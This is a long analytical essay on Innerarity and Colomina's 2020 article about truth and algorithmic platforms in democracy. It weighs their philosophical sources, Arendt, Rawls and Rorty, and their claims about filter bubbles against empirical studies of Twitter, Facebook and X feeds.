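# Daniel Innerarity and Carme Colomina on truth in algorithmic democracies

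## What is the article, and what was it responding to?

*La verdad en las democracias algorítmicas* (2020), or "Truth in algorithmic democracies", is a 13-page essay in Spanish by Daniel Innerarity, a political philosopher, and Carme Colomina, a researcher on disinformation and the European Union. It is about what happens to democratic debate when much of it takes place on privately owned online platforms, where algorithms automatically select and rank the news and opinions each person sees. Innerarity and Colomina hold that a democracy cannot work unless its citizens share some information, even though its purpose is not to find the truth. They treat private control over the selection of content as a newer and deeper problem than false content, which they consider an old one.

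In 2020 Innerarity was a professor of philosophy and a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, and he directed Globernance, an institute that studies democratic governance. Colomina, a journalist, worked at CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, and taught at the College of Europe in Belgium. CIDOB publishes *Revista CIDOB d'Afers Internacionals*, an international relations journal founded in 1982 that devotes each issue to a single theme. They coordinated issue 124, *Disinformation and power* (2020), and their essay is the first after a short introduction, on pages 11 to 23. English readers have only the abstract, which CIDOB put online as *Truth in algorithmic democracies* (2020).

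The article is an essay with no method section and no data of its own, so its empirical claims are only as strong as the studies it cites. Its 25 references include Hannah Arendt's political essays, popular books by Yuval Noah Harari and Alessandro Baricco, and a few empirical studies. The only research figure it gives, that false news is 70% more likely than true news to be retweeted, comes from other people's work on Twitter. *Inteligencia artificial y periodismo* (Manfredi Sánchez and Ufarte Ruiz, 2020), in the same issue, sets out three research questions and two hypotheses, and includes the dates on which the journal received and accepted the manuscript. The opening essay has no such dates, so it is unclear whether it went through the external double-blind review that CIDOB describes as the journal's rule.

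CIDOB's *Call for papers "Disinformation and power"* (2019) went out in March 2019 and asked for finished articles by 20 June, for publication the following spring. By then much of the world was in lockdown, but in the issue's *Introducción* (2020), dated April 2020, Innerarity and Colomina write that they had conceived the issue long before the pandemic. They also take up the World Health Organization's word "infodemic", an overload of unreliable information that spreads fast, and argue that technological surveillance against the virus had widened the advantage in information that governments and large technology companies hold over citizens. The essay itself does not mention the virus and deals with the world of 2016 to 2019.

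The article responded to a world shaped by two votes in 2016, the British referendum in June on leaving the European Union and the election of Donald Trump as US president in November. A week after Trump's victory, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. According to *'Post-truth' is Oxford Dictionaries' word of 2016* (DW, 2016), its president, Casper Grathwohl, attributed the word's rise to social media's growth as a source of news and a growing distrust of facts offered by the establishment. Seven days later, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *EU strategic communication to counteract propaganda against it by third parties* (2016), on the "growing, systematic pressure" that disinformation and propaganda put on the EU. Innerarity and Colomina cite this phrase as the view of the EU as a whole, but the vote was 304 to 179 with 208 abstentions,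 so fewer than half of the members who took part supported the resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *European Union Efforts to Counter Disinformation*, the EU saw Russia and non-state actors such as the Islamic State as the main culprits.

Yet Innerarity and Colomina wrote partly to challenge habits of thought formed in 2016. On page 16 they argue, as does the critic Michiko Kakutani, that Trump is a symptom of changes in public debate and not their cause. On pages 20 and 21 they urge readers to abandon "the logic of 2016", the preoccupation with who invents false stories and what the stories contain, and to examine the technology that spreads them.

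The essay has four parts. The first is about information overload. Anyone can now publish, so people have access to far more content than they can understand or turn into knowledge, and post-truth politics thrives on the confusion. The second part covers the decline of the press, parties, unions and parliaments, which used to select facts and put them in context. As their standing has shrunk, people have felt freer but become less able to cope with a complex world. Meanwhile, companies' algorithms have taken over much of the selecting and sort the public into like-minded groups, which Innerarity and Colomina describe with the borrowed word "cyberbalkanisation". In the third part, they draw on Arendt, John Rawls and Richard Rorty to argue that democracy is a contest of opinions that still needs shared and reliable information. The last part, "Less censorship, more ethics", concerns what to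 do. Innerarity and Colomina warn that laws against falsehood can be used to persecute opponents, and that agreements with the platforms turn companies into private censors. They want the European Union to reduce the secrecy around algorithms and to build its own model for handling data, distinct from both Silicon Valley's and China's. They conclude that it is still undecided whether the technology will strengthen citizens or repressive governments.

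### Post-truth, lying and not caring

Innerarity and Colomina write on page 13 that "post-truth" has become a commonplace label for the period after 2016, covering everything from rhetorical falsehood to the decline of objective facts and of scientific truth. (Colomina used almost the same wording two years later in Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler (2022), *Desorden informativo en la UE*, where a footnote credited it to Kakutani.) A few lines later, Innerarity and Colomina narrow the term, saying that post-truth is more than lying and is a distortion of the truth marked above all by intent.

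Oxford's definition includes no such intent. It describes circumstances in which facts influence public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do, and these can arise without anybody planning them. The essay therefore uses one word for both a climate and a technique. The two meanings are compatible if the authors mean that politicians distort the truth on purpose and the climate lets them get away with it. But evidence for the climate is not evidence of intent, and the essay offers much less evidence of intent.

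Among people who distort the truth, Innerarity and Colomina distinguish the liar from the bullshitter, a figure they take from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The liar knows the truth and carefully steers attention away from it, by twisting facts or picking words apart until their meaning changes.

Frankfurt argues in *On Bullshit* that a liar must think he knows the truth, because he has to say something he believes to be false. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, without needing to believe it is true or false, and conceals that he does not care which it is. Some of what he says may well be true. Frankfurt gives the example of Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal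 was not lying, since she did feel bad. Her fault, as Frankfurt reconstructs Wittgenstein's reaction, was that she was not even trying to get the description right. Frankfurt thinks bullshit does more damage than lying, though it sounds more innocent, because a liar has to keep track of the facts in order to avoid them, whereas someone who bullshits habitually may lose the habit of paying attention to facts at all.

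Innerarity and Colomina's portrait of the bullshitter does not quite match Frankfurt's. They suggest Trump as the type, a master illusionist who dodges the facts and knowingly builds ingenious distractions. Frankfurt could agree with this, since he counts politics and advertising among the classic settings for bullshit and describes people there who labour to get every word exactly right. But Innerarity and Colomina add that the bullshitter masks lies as truths, citing the communication scholar Silvio Waisbord, who argues that populism and post-truth communication both thrive on the breakdown of the twentieth-century media order. Someone who masks a lie must believe the statement is false, which makes him a liar in Frankfurt's sense. One politician can be both a liar and a bullshitter, so the portrait may be fair to Trump while blurring the concept it is meant to illustrate. Innerarity and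 Colomina blur it further on page 17, where they say in passing that a lie can be involuntary. Frankfurt's account rules this out, because a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith is mistaken rather than lying.

There is also some doubt about whether Frankfurt's bullshitter fits post-truth politics. Hyvonen (2018) contrasts bullshit, which is indifferent to truth but carefully crafted, with post-truth political speech, which is careless and includes outright lies that anyone could check. This overstates the difference, since Frankfurt allows for careless bullshit as well as the polished kind. But if much post-truth speech is careless, and its speakers are not always conscious of lying, then deliberate distortion is a poor general definition of it, which is a problem for Innerarity and Colomina.

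Innerarity and Colomina take another term for carelessness from the British philosopher Quassim Cassam. In *Epistemic Insouciance*, Cassam (2018) defines epistemic insouciance as not much caring whether what one believes fits the facts or has good evidence behind it. Insouciance is an attitude rather than an act, so calling a politician insouciant is different from calling him a liar. The attitude mainly produces bullshit, but it can also lead someone to refuse to look at certain evidence. Innerarity and Colomina, who cite Cassam's 2019 book, apply the idea to voters as well as politicians. This is significant because it places part of the problem in the audience's attitudes, which changing a platform's algorithm would not directly fix.

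Their best-known example shows why the term is useful. Shortly before the referendum, Faisal Islam of Sky News asked Michael Gove, a government minister and a leader of the Leave campaign, how many independent authorities on the economy shared his view that Britain would gain by leaving the European Union. Gove replied that the people of Britain had had enough of experts. In Cassam's account, Gove treated the demand for evidence as something he need not meet, without making a false claim about the economy. The essay's other example, the phrase "alternative facts" from Trump's counsellor Kellyanne Conway, fits the term less clearly, because someone who offers alternative facts still claims to have facts.

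Cassam also distinguishes insouciance from epistemic malevolence, a distinction that Innerarity and Colomina leave out and could have used. Epistemic malevolence is the philosopher Jason Baehr's term for opposition to knowledge as such, and Cassam's example is the "tobacco strategy" of instilling doubt about respectable sources of evidence. Malevolence is a policy that people can adopt or drop, whereas insouciance usually involves no decision. On page 14 of their essay, Innerarity and Colomina describe a kind of post-truth that offers no rival model and is meant only to add to the confusion. That is a policy, and one could look for the people behind it, but looking for a culprit would be a waste of time in the case of the indifferent voter on page 17, who has no policy.

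They are warier of "fake news". Authoritarian and populist leaders, they note, like to present themselves as victims of conspiring journalists, and the label quickly became a weapon against any criticism or dissent. CIDOB had made the same point in the call for papers, writing that the existence of disinformation lets a politician dismiss an unwelcome headline as fake. A group of experts advising the European Commission had by then rejected the term too, both because politicians used it this way and because, as Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler explain, much of the material is not wholly false and does not look like news. Examples include automated accounts, targeted advertising and screenshots taken out of context.

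Innerarity and Colomina prefer the word disinformation and use it throughout the essay without defining it. Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler give the Commission's definition: verifiably false or misleading information that people create and spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is also false, but the people who spread it believe it. The two differ in intent, which an outsider often cannot see, and the same false story can be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it shares it. Mal-information is true but private material that someone publishes to hurt a person, an institution or a country.

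### Two senses of "algorithmic democracy"

The other half of the title, "algorithmic democracy", has two meanings, which Innerarity and Colomina present on page 19 as extremes. At one extreme, it means government with the help of machines, or even by machines, that are supposedly free of human emotion and therefore neutral. They take this meaning from the Spanish ethicist Patrici Calvo, and their sentence closely follows the abstract of his article.

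Calvo's *Democracia algorítmica* (2019) considers real attempts to elect algorithms. In April 2018, one ran under the name Michihito Matsuda in Tama New Town, a district of Tokyo. The campaign promised to replace the emotional weaknesses of human politicians with data and statistical analysis, and came third with more than 4,000 votes. A New Zealand project called SAM hoped to put forward a virtual politician in the 2020 elections. Calvo finds the same reasoning behind all such schemes: because people are selfish and corruptible, a model should collect everyone's preferences, opinions and habits and use them to compute the greatest good for the greatest number.

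Calvo thinks the reasoning fails at several points. People who are constantly online produce more data, so they would count for more than the poor or the rural. The models are so opaque that hardly anyone could contest a decision, and it would be unclear who was responsible for a harmful one. Selfish humans would still have designed the models; Calvo reports that a former Google employee and a vice-president of the mobile company Softbank were behind Matsuda. He also argues that the common good is not a sum of preferences, citing the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which were monstrous despite wide public acceptance in Germany. Innerarity and Colomina keep little of these objections beyond the word "supposed" before "neutrality".

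At the other extreme are people who say that the public already lives in an algorithmic democracy, an online space of "poisoned fiction", in the essay's phrase, built by algorithms that serve particular interests. In their view, public debate is no longer real. Calvo has since written about something close to this in the same journal, discussing attempts to flood the internet with synthetic content to manipulate public opinion for the benefit of particular groups (Saura García and Calvo, 2024).

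The two senses concern different questions, though Innerarity and Colomina present them as opposites. One is about who makes the decisions and the other about how citizens form the opinions meant to guide those decisions, so a country could have both at once. The essay relies mainly on the second, since nearly all its discussion of algorithms concerns the selection of information. But Innerarity and Colomina stop short of the extreme they describe, in which debate has turned into fiction. On the same page they insist that "true" and "false" must remain categories people can use if there is to be a common world to save, which would make little sense if that had already happened.

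## If democracy does not aim at truth, why does it need it?

On page 18 of their essay, Innerarity and Colomina write that a democracy is not especially interested in making the truth shine. Yet a page later comes their demand that "true" and "false" stay usable. Both claims can be right, but the reasoning that connects them is scattered over pages 17 to 20, and readers have to assemble it themselves. It runs roughly like this:

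1. Democracy is government by opinion, and therefore by discussion.
2. Anyone who claims to hold the whole truth closes the discussion.
3. So the state must not fix the truth by law.
4. Yet people cannot discuss anything without information that they share and can trust, so "true" and "false" must stay usable.
5. So a democracy may fight falsehood only where it guarantees pluralism.

Innerarity and Colomina begin by quoting the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who says that democracy is government by discussion because it is government by opinion. If political questions had answers that a specialist could look up, citizens would have nothing to discuss. But opinion alone does not make a democracy. Arendt (1967), in *Truth and Politics*, quotes James Madison's remark that all governments rest on opinion, and adds that even a tyrant needs the support of people who think as he does. In a democracy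 the opinions belong to equals who are free to contradict one another, so discussion matters more to what makes a government democratic than Urbinati's remark suggests.

### What Rawls, Arendt and Rorty wrote

Innerarity and Colomina rely on three philosophers for the claim that the whole truth closes discussion, and they give each about a sentence.

They treat Rawls most accurately. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) objects to "the zeal to embody the whole truth in politics". Under what he calls public reason, judges, officials and candidates arguing about the constitution or basic justice should offer reasons that citizens of other faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. The heretic Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could expect him to accept the reasons. By the whole truth, Rawls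 means a complete religious or secular doctrine, not facts such as the unemployment rate.

Innerarity and Colomina leave out how narrow Rawls's rule is. It exempts civil society and media of every kind, where most of the debate that worries them takes place. Someone who posts online that scripture settles the question of abortion does not break it. They also miss that Rawls, whom they cite on the danger of truth, supports their claim that democracy needs information. A few pages later, he says that a democracy cannot make crucial decisions without a public informed about pressing problems, and that far-sighted leaders cannot persuade "a misinformed and cynical public" to accept sound reforms.

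They also take Arendt's phrase "tyranny of truth" out of context. (They date it to 1961, but Arendt published the essay in *The New Yorker* in 1967 and added it to the book they cite a year later.) Arendt imagines a philosopher who fails to win over the multitude and, like Plato, looks for a tyrant with philosophical leanings. If he succeeded, he might set up one of the "tyrannies of 'truth'" familiar from political utopias. The truth in this passage is about how people should live, not about facts.

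Innerarity and Colomina also cite Arendt for the idea that truth is part of political emancipation, an awakening that would let people challenge leaders' lies. She is more guarded in *Truth and Politics*. She grants that facts can strengthen the claims of ethnic and social groups, but thinks that stating facts normally leads to no action and even inclines people to accept things as they are. In her view, truthfulness becomes a political force on its own only where a community lies on principle, because anyone who tells the truth there has already begun to act.

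The paraphrase of Rorty is the loosest. According to the article, he held that democracy is worth more than truth, but the title of the essay it cites, "The Priority of Democracy to Philosophy", refers to philosophy rather than truth. Rorty (1986), in *La primacía de la democracia frente a la filosofía*, a Spanish translation of that essay, starts from Thomas Jefferson's remark that it does him no harm if his neighbour believes in twenty gods or none. Jefferson helped make respectable the idea that citizens can run a democracy together without agreeing on ultimate questions. Scialabba (2025), in *Why giving up Truth could save democracy*, similarly describes Rorty's wider view as being that philosophy cannot supply the foundation for any social order and that politics should rest on solidarity instead.

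Elsewhere Rorty did say something closer to what the article attributes to him. In *A Genealogy for Post-Truth Democracies*, the Spanish political scientist Manuel Arias Maldonado (2020) describes a 2002 debate between Rorty and the philosopher Pascal Engel. By his account, Rorty ranked social usefulness above truth, denied that some ways of talking fit the world better than others, and held that people can only justify their beliefs to an audience. Relying on this view is risky for Innerarity and Colomina. If a group's members all accept the same false figure, they have justified it to the audience they care about, and it is hard to see what calling it false would add. Rorty could reply that the group should try to justify the figure to a wider audience. Engel answers more simply that people can have good reasons for a belief and still be wrong about how things are. Innerarity and Colomina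 need Engel's point if they are to keep calling claims false, and they need nothing from Rorty beyond the modest claim about Jefferson's neighbour.

### Does Arendt's distinction remove the conflict?

The claim that truth closes discussion seems to conflict with the claim that discussion needs truth. Arendt's distinction between rational and factual truth, which the article does not mention, might remove the conflict. Rational truth covers mathematics, science and philosophy, while factual truth concerns events and circumstances. Rational truths include the theorem that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles and, if it is true, Socrates' claim that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out, is a factual truth.

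Arendt thinks facts are more fragile than theorems. If every geometry book burned, someone might work out the theorems again, but nobody can deduce a forgotten event. People know facts through witnesses and records, and the threat to them is usually lying rather than error, which is the threat to theorems. People also form their opinions about facts. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed," she writes, and very different opinions can be legitimate as long as they respect the facts.

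On this reading most of the conflict disappears, because doctrines about how everyone should live close the discussion, while facts make it possible. Arias Maldonado writes in a later conference paper, *Verdad política, posverdad, democracia*, that pluralism about values is compatible with monism about facts. People can agree on how much the planet has warmed and still disagree in good faith about whether to shrink the economy or build nuclear power stations. Robin (2018), in *On Liars, Politics, Michiko Kakutani, Martin Jay, and Hannah Arendt*, warns against merging the two sorts of truth. He suspects the historian Martin Jay of doing this when Jay moves from saying that truth has no place in politics to saying that lying belongs there.

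A page after separating facts from opinions, Arendt calls her own claim that they are not antagonistic "a half-truth", because facts are also coercive. People can argue with an unwelcome opinion or compromise on it, but they cannot bargain over whether Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914. Facts must be acknowledged and leave no room for debate, yet debate is the essence of political life.

This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because establishing a fact still leaves people free to argue about what to do. It is harder to decide who should establish the facts. Witnesses make mistakes and people forge documents, and Arendt admits that there is no higher authority to appeal to when witnesses disagree. The state should not fix facts by law, because a government with that power could declare convenient ones. It should not settle how people should live either, but that is because nobody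 can do so on everyone else's behalf. Somebody can establish how many people crossed a border, but a government with an interest in the answer is a poor choice.

Arendt's own answer is to rely on courts, universities and the press, which a free state protects even though, or because, they tell it things it does not want to hear. Arias Maldonado gives a more recent example from the Netherlands, where an independent public agency estimates before each campaign how every party's programme would affect the public finances. The agency does not ban anything, and voters can ignore its estimates.

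Innerarity and Colomina support their case against official truth with a sentence from a 2017 essay by Arias Maldonado. He writes that, according to liberal theory, the public sphere exists for free discussion in search of the truth, which is elusive and provisional, and that nobody can shield this truth without contradiction. The sentence fits awkwardly with their argument because it gives public discussion the very aim that they say democracy lacks. They could answer that people may discuss to find the truth and vote to decide. The sentence also gives only part of Arias Maldonado's view. In *A Genealogy for Post-Truth Democracies*, he recommends shielding established facts and letting people argue over how to interpret them, though he admits that nobody quite knows how to do this.

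The article's conclusion that the fight against falsehood "can only" take place where pluralism is guaranteed could be a moral or a practical claim. It may mean that a state without free opposition has no right to police falsehood, or that such a state would fail at this because nobody could expose the state's own false statements. Both readings are plausible, and the practical one follows more directly from Arendt's worry about who establishes the facts.

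### A dispute over immigration

Suppose a country's statistical office counts 40,000 arrivals in a year and its parliament debates a cap of 25,000. Supporters of the cap say that housing and schools cannot keep up. Opponents say that hospitals need staff and that the country owes refuge to people in danger. Both sides accept the count, but no one can look up the right cap, because it depends on how much a family's wait for a flat should weigh against an unfilled hospital job. They can still bargain. They could, for example, exempt nurses, raise the cap to 30,000 and check in a year whether arrivals stayed below it. A politician who declared the matter closed because God or the nation's destiny required a cap of zero would be claiming the whole truth in Rawls's sense.

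Now suppose that supporters of the cap reject the count and say the office is hiding the real figure of 150,000. A cap of 25,000 now means a cut of 15,000 to one side and 125,000 to the other. The two sides have no way to test a compromise, and they end up arguing about who is lying instead of about immigration. If the office reports 28,000 arrivals the following year, opponents will think the policy worked, while supporters will think the office has become better at hiding arrivals.

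It matters how people reject the count. A critic might point out that the office includes only those who register, and suggest comparing its figure with school rolls and border records. That is an ordinary factual dispute, and a law protecting the official figure would silence the person most likely to correct it. Someone who accepts no source because the higher number feels right is doing something different. Arias Maldonado uses almost this case to argue against Rorty that sincerity cannot be the only test, since a person who misstates the number of migrants may be perfectly sincere. Arendt asks for slightly too much when she says that the facts must not be in dispute, because people can discuss policy while disputing a figure, provided they agree on some way of settling it.

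It is also possible that both sides accept the figure of 40,000 when the office has made a mistake and the true number is 90,000. Their discussion would go smoothly, but the resulting policy would be based on the wrong number. Innerarity and Colomina ask for information that is both shared and true, without separating the two requirements. Shared information is enough to keep the discussion going, even if it is false. The obvious reason for also wanting it to be true is that people make bad decisions on false information, but that reason is awkward for them because they say that democracy does not aim at truth.

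### Does democracy's authority depend on being right?

Epistemic democrats have developed that reason into a theory that democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. Neither they nor Arias Maldonado, whose doubts about post-truth are discussed below, was replying to Innerarity and Colomina. The best-known epistemic arguments, by the philosophers David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, predate the article, and Arias Maldonado does not cite it in either of his papers.

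Estlund asks why people should vote rather than toss a coin. A coin toss is perfectly fair, so it would do just as well if fairness were all that mattered. Most people would refuse to decide that way, presumably because they expect discussion and voting to do better than chance. Landemore goes further and argues that the many can be expected to decide better than the few. People who think differently make different mistakes and notice different parts of a problem. Since nobody knows in advance whose perspective a future problem will require, the safest policy is to include everyone.

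Innerarity and Colomina may be too quick to say that democracy aims at deciding and not at truth. A parliament that banned a safe vaccine after a free and full debate would have made a mistake, and calling democracy a regime of opinion does not explain what the mistake was.

The best reply is that Innerarity and Colomina could make the much weaker claim that democracy does not exist *only* to find the truth, and lose nothing their argument requires. They want to deny that knowing the truth gives someone a right to rule, and Estlund denies this too. He thinks being right does not make anyone the boss, because others can reasonably doubt any proposed list of the wise. Innerarity and Colomina also ask on page 18 for trustworthy information so that public debate can be of good quality, which suggests that they care how decisions turn out.

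People would still disagree about whether a question like the size of an immigration cap has a correct answer. Arias Maldonado thinks that such questions do not, although facts can rule out some proposals. Estlund can work with a modest standard, by which a good procedure tends to avoid disasters such as war and famine, and few people would say it is a matter of opinion whether famine is bad.

Arias Maldonado finds Estlund's theory incomplete unless one adds that democracies decide better *because* they give no central power the right to determine what is true. Otherwise, he says, a dictatorship with better results might be preferable. That is a little unfair to Estlund, who also requires that the arrangement be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, which a dictatorship would not be. But the addition is good because it makes pluralism a way of catching errors as well as a safeguard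 of freedom. It gives Innerarity and Colomina a reason to oppose official truth that an epistemic democrat could share.

### Was there an age of truth before post-truth?

Arias Maldonado doubts the idea of post-truth on historical grounds. "There was never a golden age of truth," he writes in the 2020 paper, and he thinks there could not have been one in a democracy, where interpretations of the facts are supposed to clash. When most people relied on a single news bulletin, they believed what it told them, but it was not necessarily true. Digital media have opened the public sphere to people who used to be silent, so disagreement that was always there can now be heard. He prefers the word "post-factualism", meaning that facts have lost some of their power to persuade. He thinks people still believe in truth, but in their own version of it.

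Arias Maldonado also doubts that false stories reach as far as people fear. He cites an estimate that the 20 leading fake stories of 2016 drew about 8.7 million shares, comments and reactions on Facebook between August and the American election. That would be roughly 0.006% of all such activity in that period if each of the site's 1.5 billion users had acted once a day. This figure doesn't measure how many people the stories persuaded, and he says he knows of no research that has isolated their effect on votes.

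Innerarity and Colomina have already conceded much of this. They write on page 18 that truth has always been an exception in history, and that the world was never as docile as people who now denounce lies on social media like to pretend. So his objection weakens popular talk of a post-truth era more than it weakens their essay. But if truth has always been exceptional, it is hard to see how democratic debate can depend on it.

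The most sensible answer is that democracy depends on truth only to a degree. A country can be full of myths and still agree on who won an election and roughly how many people arrived last year. Arias Maldonado needs the same answer, because he ends by calling for the "restoration" of facts as the basis for debate, which assumes that they once were.

On page 18, Innerarity and Colomina say that the shared information on which democratic discussion depends is *now* breaking up into silos. The word "now" makes this a claim about what has changed, so they cannot defend it by citing Arendt, Rawls and Rorty. They need evidence of what people saw and believed before and after the platforms arrived.

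## Do platforms divide citizens into separate truths?

Between pages 12 and 18, Innerarity and Colomina make a causal argument that platforms have divided citizens into separate truths. It begins with the overload of content and the decline of the press, parties and unions, a loss of go-betweens that they call disintermediation. They also use Innerarity's phrase "the uberisation of truth", because producers and consumers of information deal with each other directly, as drivers and passengers do through an app. Algorithms replace the go-betweens and show people the world that, by the algorithms' calculations, they ought to want to see. Users end up in small, inward-looking communities, "silos of different truths" that they share only with people like themselves. The essay adds that the information they consume there feeds real polarisation, even if it is false.

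The silos Innerarity and Colomina describe resemble the "filter bubble", the American activist Eli Pariser's term for the narrowed view of the world that personalised selection gives a user. They do not cite Pariser, and the only bubble their essay mentions is one built on the false premise that social networks represent public opinion. A filter bubble differs from an echo chamber, which is a group whose members hear mostly views like their own. People can build an echo chamber without an algorithm by following only accounts they agree with. If a company's ranking created the silos, the company could open them by changing the ranking, but silos that people chose for themselves might well survive the change. The essay describes both causes, with users seeking out others like themselves on page 15 and algorithms doing the sorting on page 16, but does not indicate how much each contributes.

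It is also unclear how solid the silos are. On page 18, Innerarity and Colomina borrow Baricco's image of online groups as clots that form and dissolve quickly, ready to regroup around the next issue. People who keep regrouping would keep meeting new people, so they would be less isolated than the word "silo" suggests.

### What the 1997 model predicts

The word "cyberbalkanisation" comes from Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's *Electronic Communities* (1997). They asked whether easier communication online would create a global village or split people into special-interest groups, and built a mathematical model of when each would happen.

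Everyone in the model starts with knowledge of one topic and learns about others through contacts. Because attention is scarce, each person can deal with only a limited number of contacts, however many people the network puts within reach. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson calculated that a person reading a page every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over five years to read the pages that one search engine added in a month of 1996.

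If attention were unlimited, connecting everybody would end fragmentation by giving them all the same knowledge. With limited attention, the outcome depends on whom people choose to talk to. Suppose each person has C contacts and there are T equally common topics. If people choose contacts regardless of topic, the overlap in knowledge between two people who started with different topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, is (C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T). With eight contacts and ten topics, the overlap is about 0.89. If everyone chooses only contacts who started with the same topic as they did, it is zero.

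Whether online connection fragments or integrates a society depends on how people's tastes compare with their surroundings. A village baker runs into the butcher and the brewer whether he wants to or not, but online he can talk to bakers all day. Connection fragments a society when people prefer narrower company than their neighbourhood provides, and even a mild preference is enough. It integrates a society when people's tastes are broader than their neighbourhood, as they might be for a curious person in a town where everybody votes the same way. Being able to keep more contacts doesn't help if people just add more of the same kind. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson conclude that "no single scenario is inevitable".

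Innerarity and Colomina treat this conditional result as a description of the present. That requires evidence that people's tastes are narrower than their offline surroundings, and they give none. In their 1997 paper, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson do foresee something like platform curation, in which a company's algorithms select and rank what each user sees. They mention filters that others might apply on people's behalf without their knowledge, and a feedback loop in which filtering sharpens the tastes it serves. But they only sketch this loop and don't derive it from their model.

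A bigger gap between the model and the essay is that the model is about topics, not truths. A baker who knows nothing about brewing doesn't disagree with the brewer about anything. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson state in a footnote that they assume "negative" knowledge does not exist, so nobody in the model can hold a belief that contradicts somebody else's. In their conclusion, they worry that people who screen out opposing views will reinforce their biases and that this may harm democracy. The worry is sensible, but it is not a result of the model.

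### What the Twitter data show about false news

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), the essay's other main source, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from Twitter's start in 2006 to 2017. In these chains, about 3 million people shared stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people in a chain, while the top 1% of false chains commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

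The 70% figure for retweets that Innerarity and Colomina cite comes from a statistical model that controls for the original poster's number of followers, activity, account age and verified status. Controlling for these factors matters less than one might think, because people who spread false news had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true news.

Fact-checkers may pick unusual stories, so three students independently checked a second sample of 13,240 chains that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. Vosoughi and colleagues also compared the data with and without automated accounts, or bots. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so the difference in spread had to come from people. False stories were more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, but the study could not establish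 that novelty caused the retweets.

A longer chain doesn't prove that a story reached more people in total, because a story starts a new chain every time somebody posts it independently, and true stories were more likely than false ones to have more than 1,000 separate chains. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, comparing true and false chains of equal size. Bigger chains tend to be deeper and broader because of their size, and once the sizes matched, nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. True and false news seem to spread by much the same mechanism, except that false news is more infectious. This fits the 70% figure well, but not the idea that false news has its own way of spreading.

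None of this shows that ranking algorithms are to blame. The data record who retweeted a story but not how prominently Twitter displayed it. Twitter also did not rank posts for most of the period, since it introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, according to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). An algorithm that favours whatever people share would presumably spread false stories further, but Vosoughi and colleagues did not test this. The policies they recommend, such as labels, are aimed at users' behaviour.

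Innerarity and Colomina quote the finding about humans and bots accurately on page 17, and they accept that "we are all part of the process". But four pages later they ask how to manage a technological architecture that increases the virality of falsehood "exponentially". The study does not support that claim. It does not support the claim about silos either, because it measured how far stories travelled, not whether they stayed inside one political camp.

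### What people see

Meta, Facebook's owner, let outside academics use its data to study the 2020 American election campaign. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of posts from like-minded sources.

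Most people's feeds lean toward like-minded sources but don't shut out other views. News made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and politics made up a similar share. A "like-minded source" could also be a cousin posting holiday photographs. Some users were more enclosed than others. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, mentions a bubble among some conservative users.

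Since people choose their own friends and pages, these figures cannot show what the algorithm contributed. Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), tested this by giving some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their view somewhat. But on both platforms they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The algorithm had apparently been limiting such content, whereas Innerarity and Colomina's account alone would lead a reader to expect the opposite.

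In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. The algorithmic feed also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

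This shows a private company's algorithm replacing journalists with activists, which is close to what Innerarity and Colomina fear. But it undermines another part of their essay, because the algorithm did not simply show people their own side. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Both shares are low, but X's algorithm showed Democrats slightly more from the other side, which they probably would not have chosen. It did favour each user's own side when it showed activists' posts. Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies found little evidence of filter bubbles on Google's search engine or YouTube.

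### What people believe

A skewed feed matters to the essay's argument only if it changes what people believe. Nyhan and colleagues tested this in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. From late September to late December 2020, they ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in some users' feeds. The share of posts from such sources fell to 36.2% in this group and stayed at 53.7% in the comparison group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects (those up to 0.12 standard deviations). The chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues tested did not significantly change political attitudes or knowledge either.

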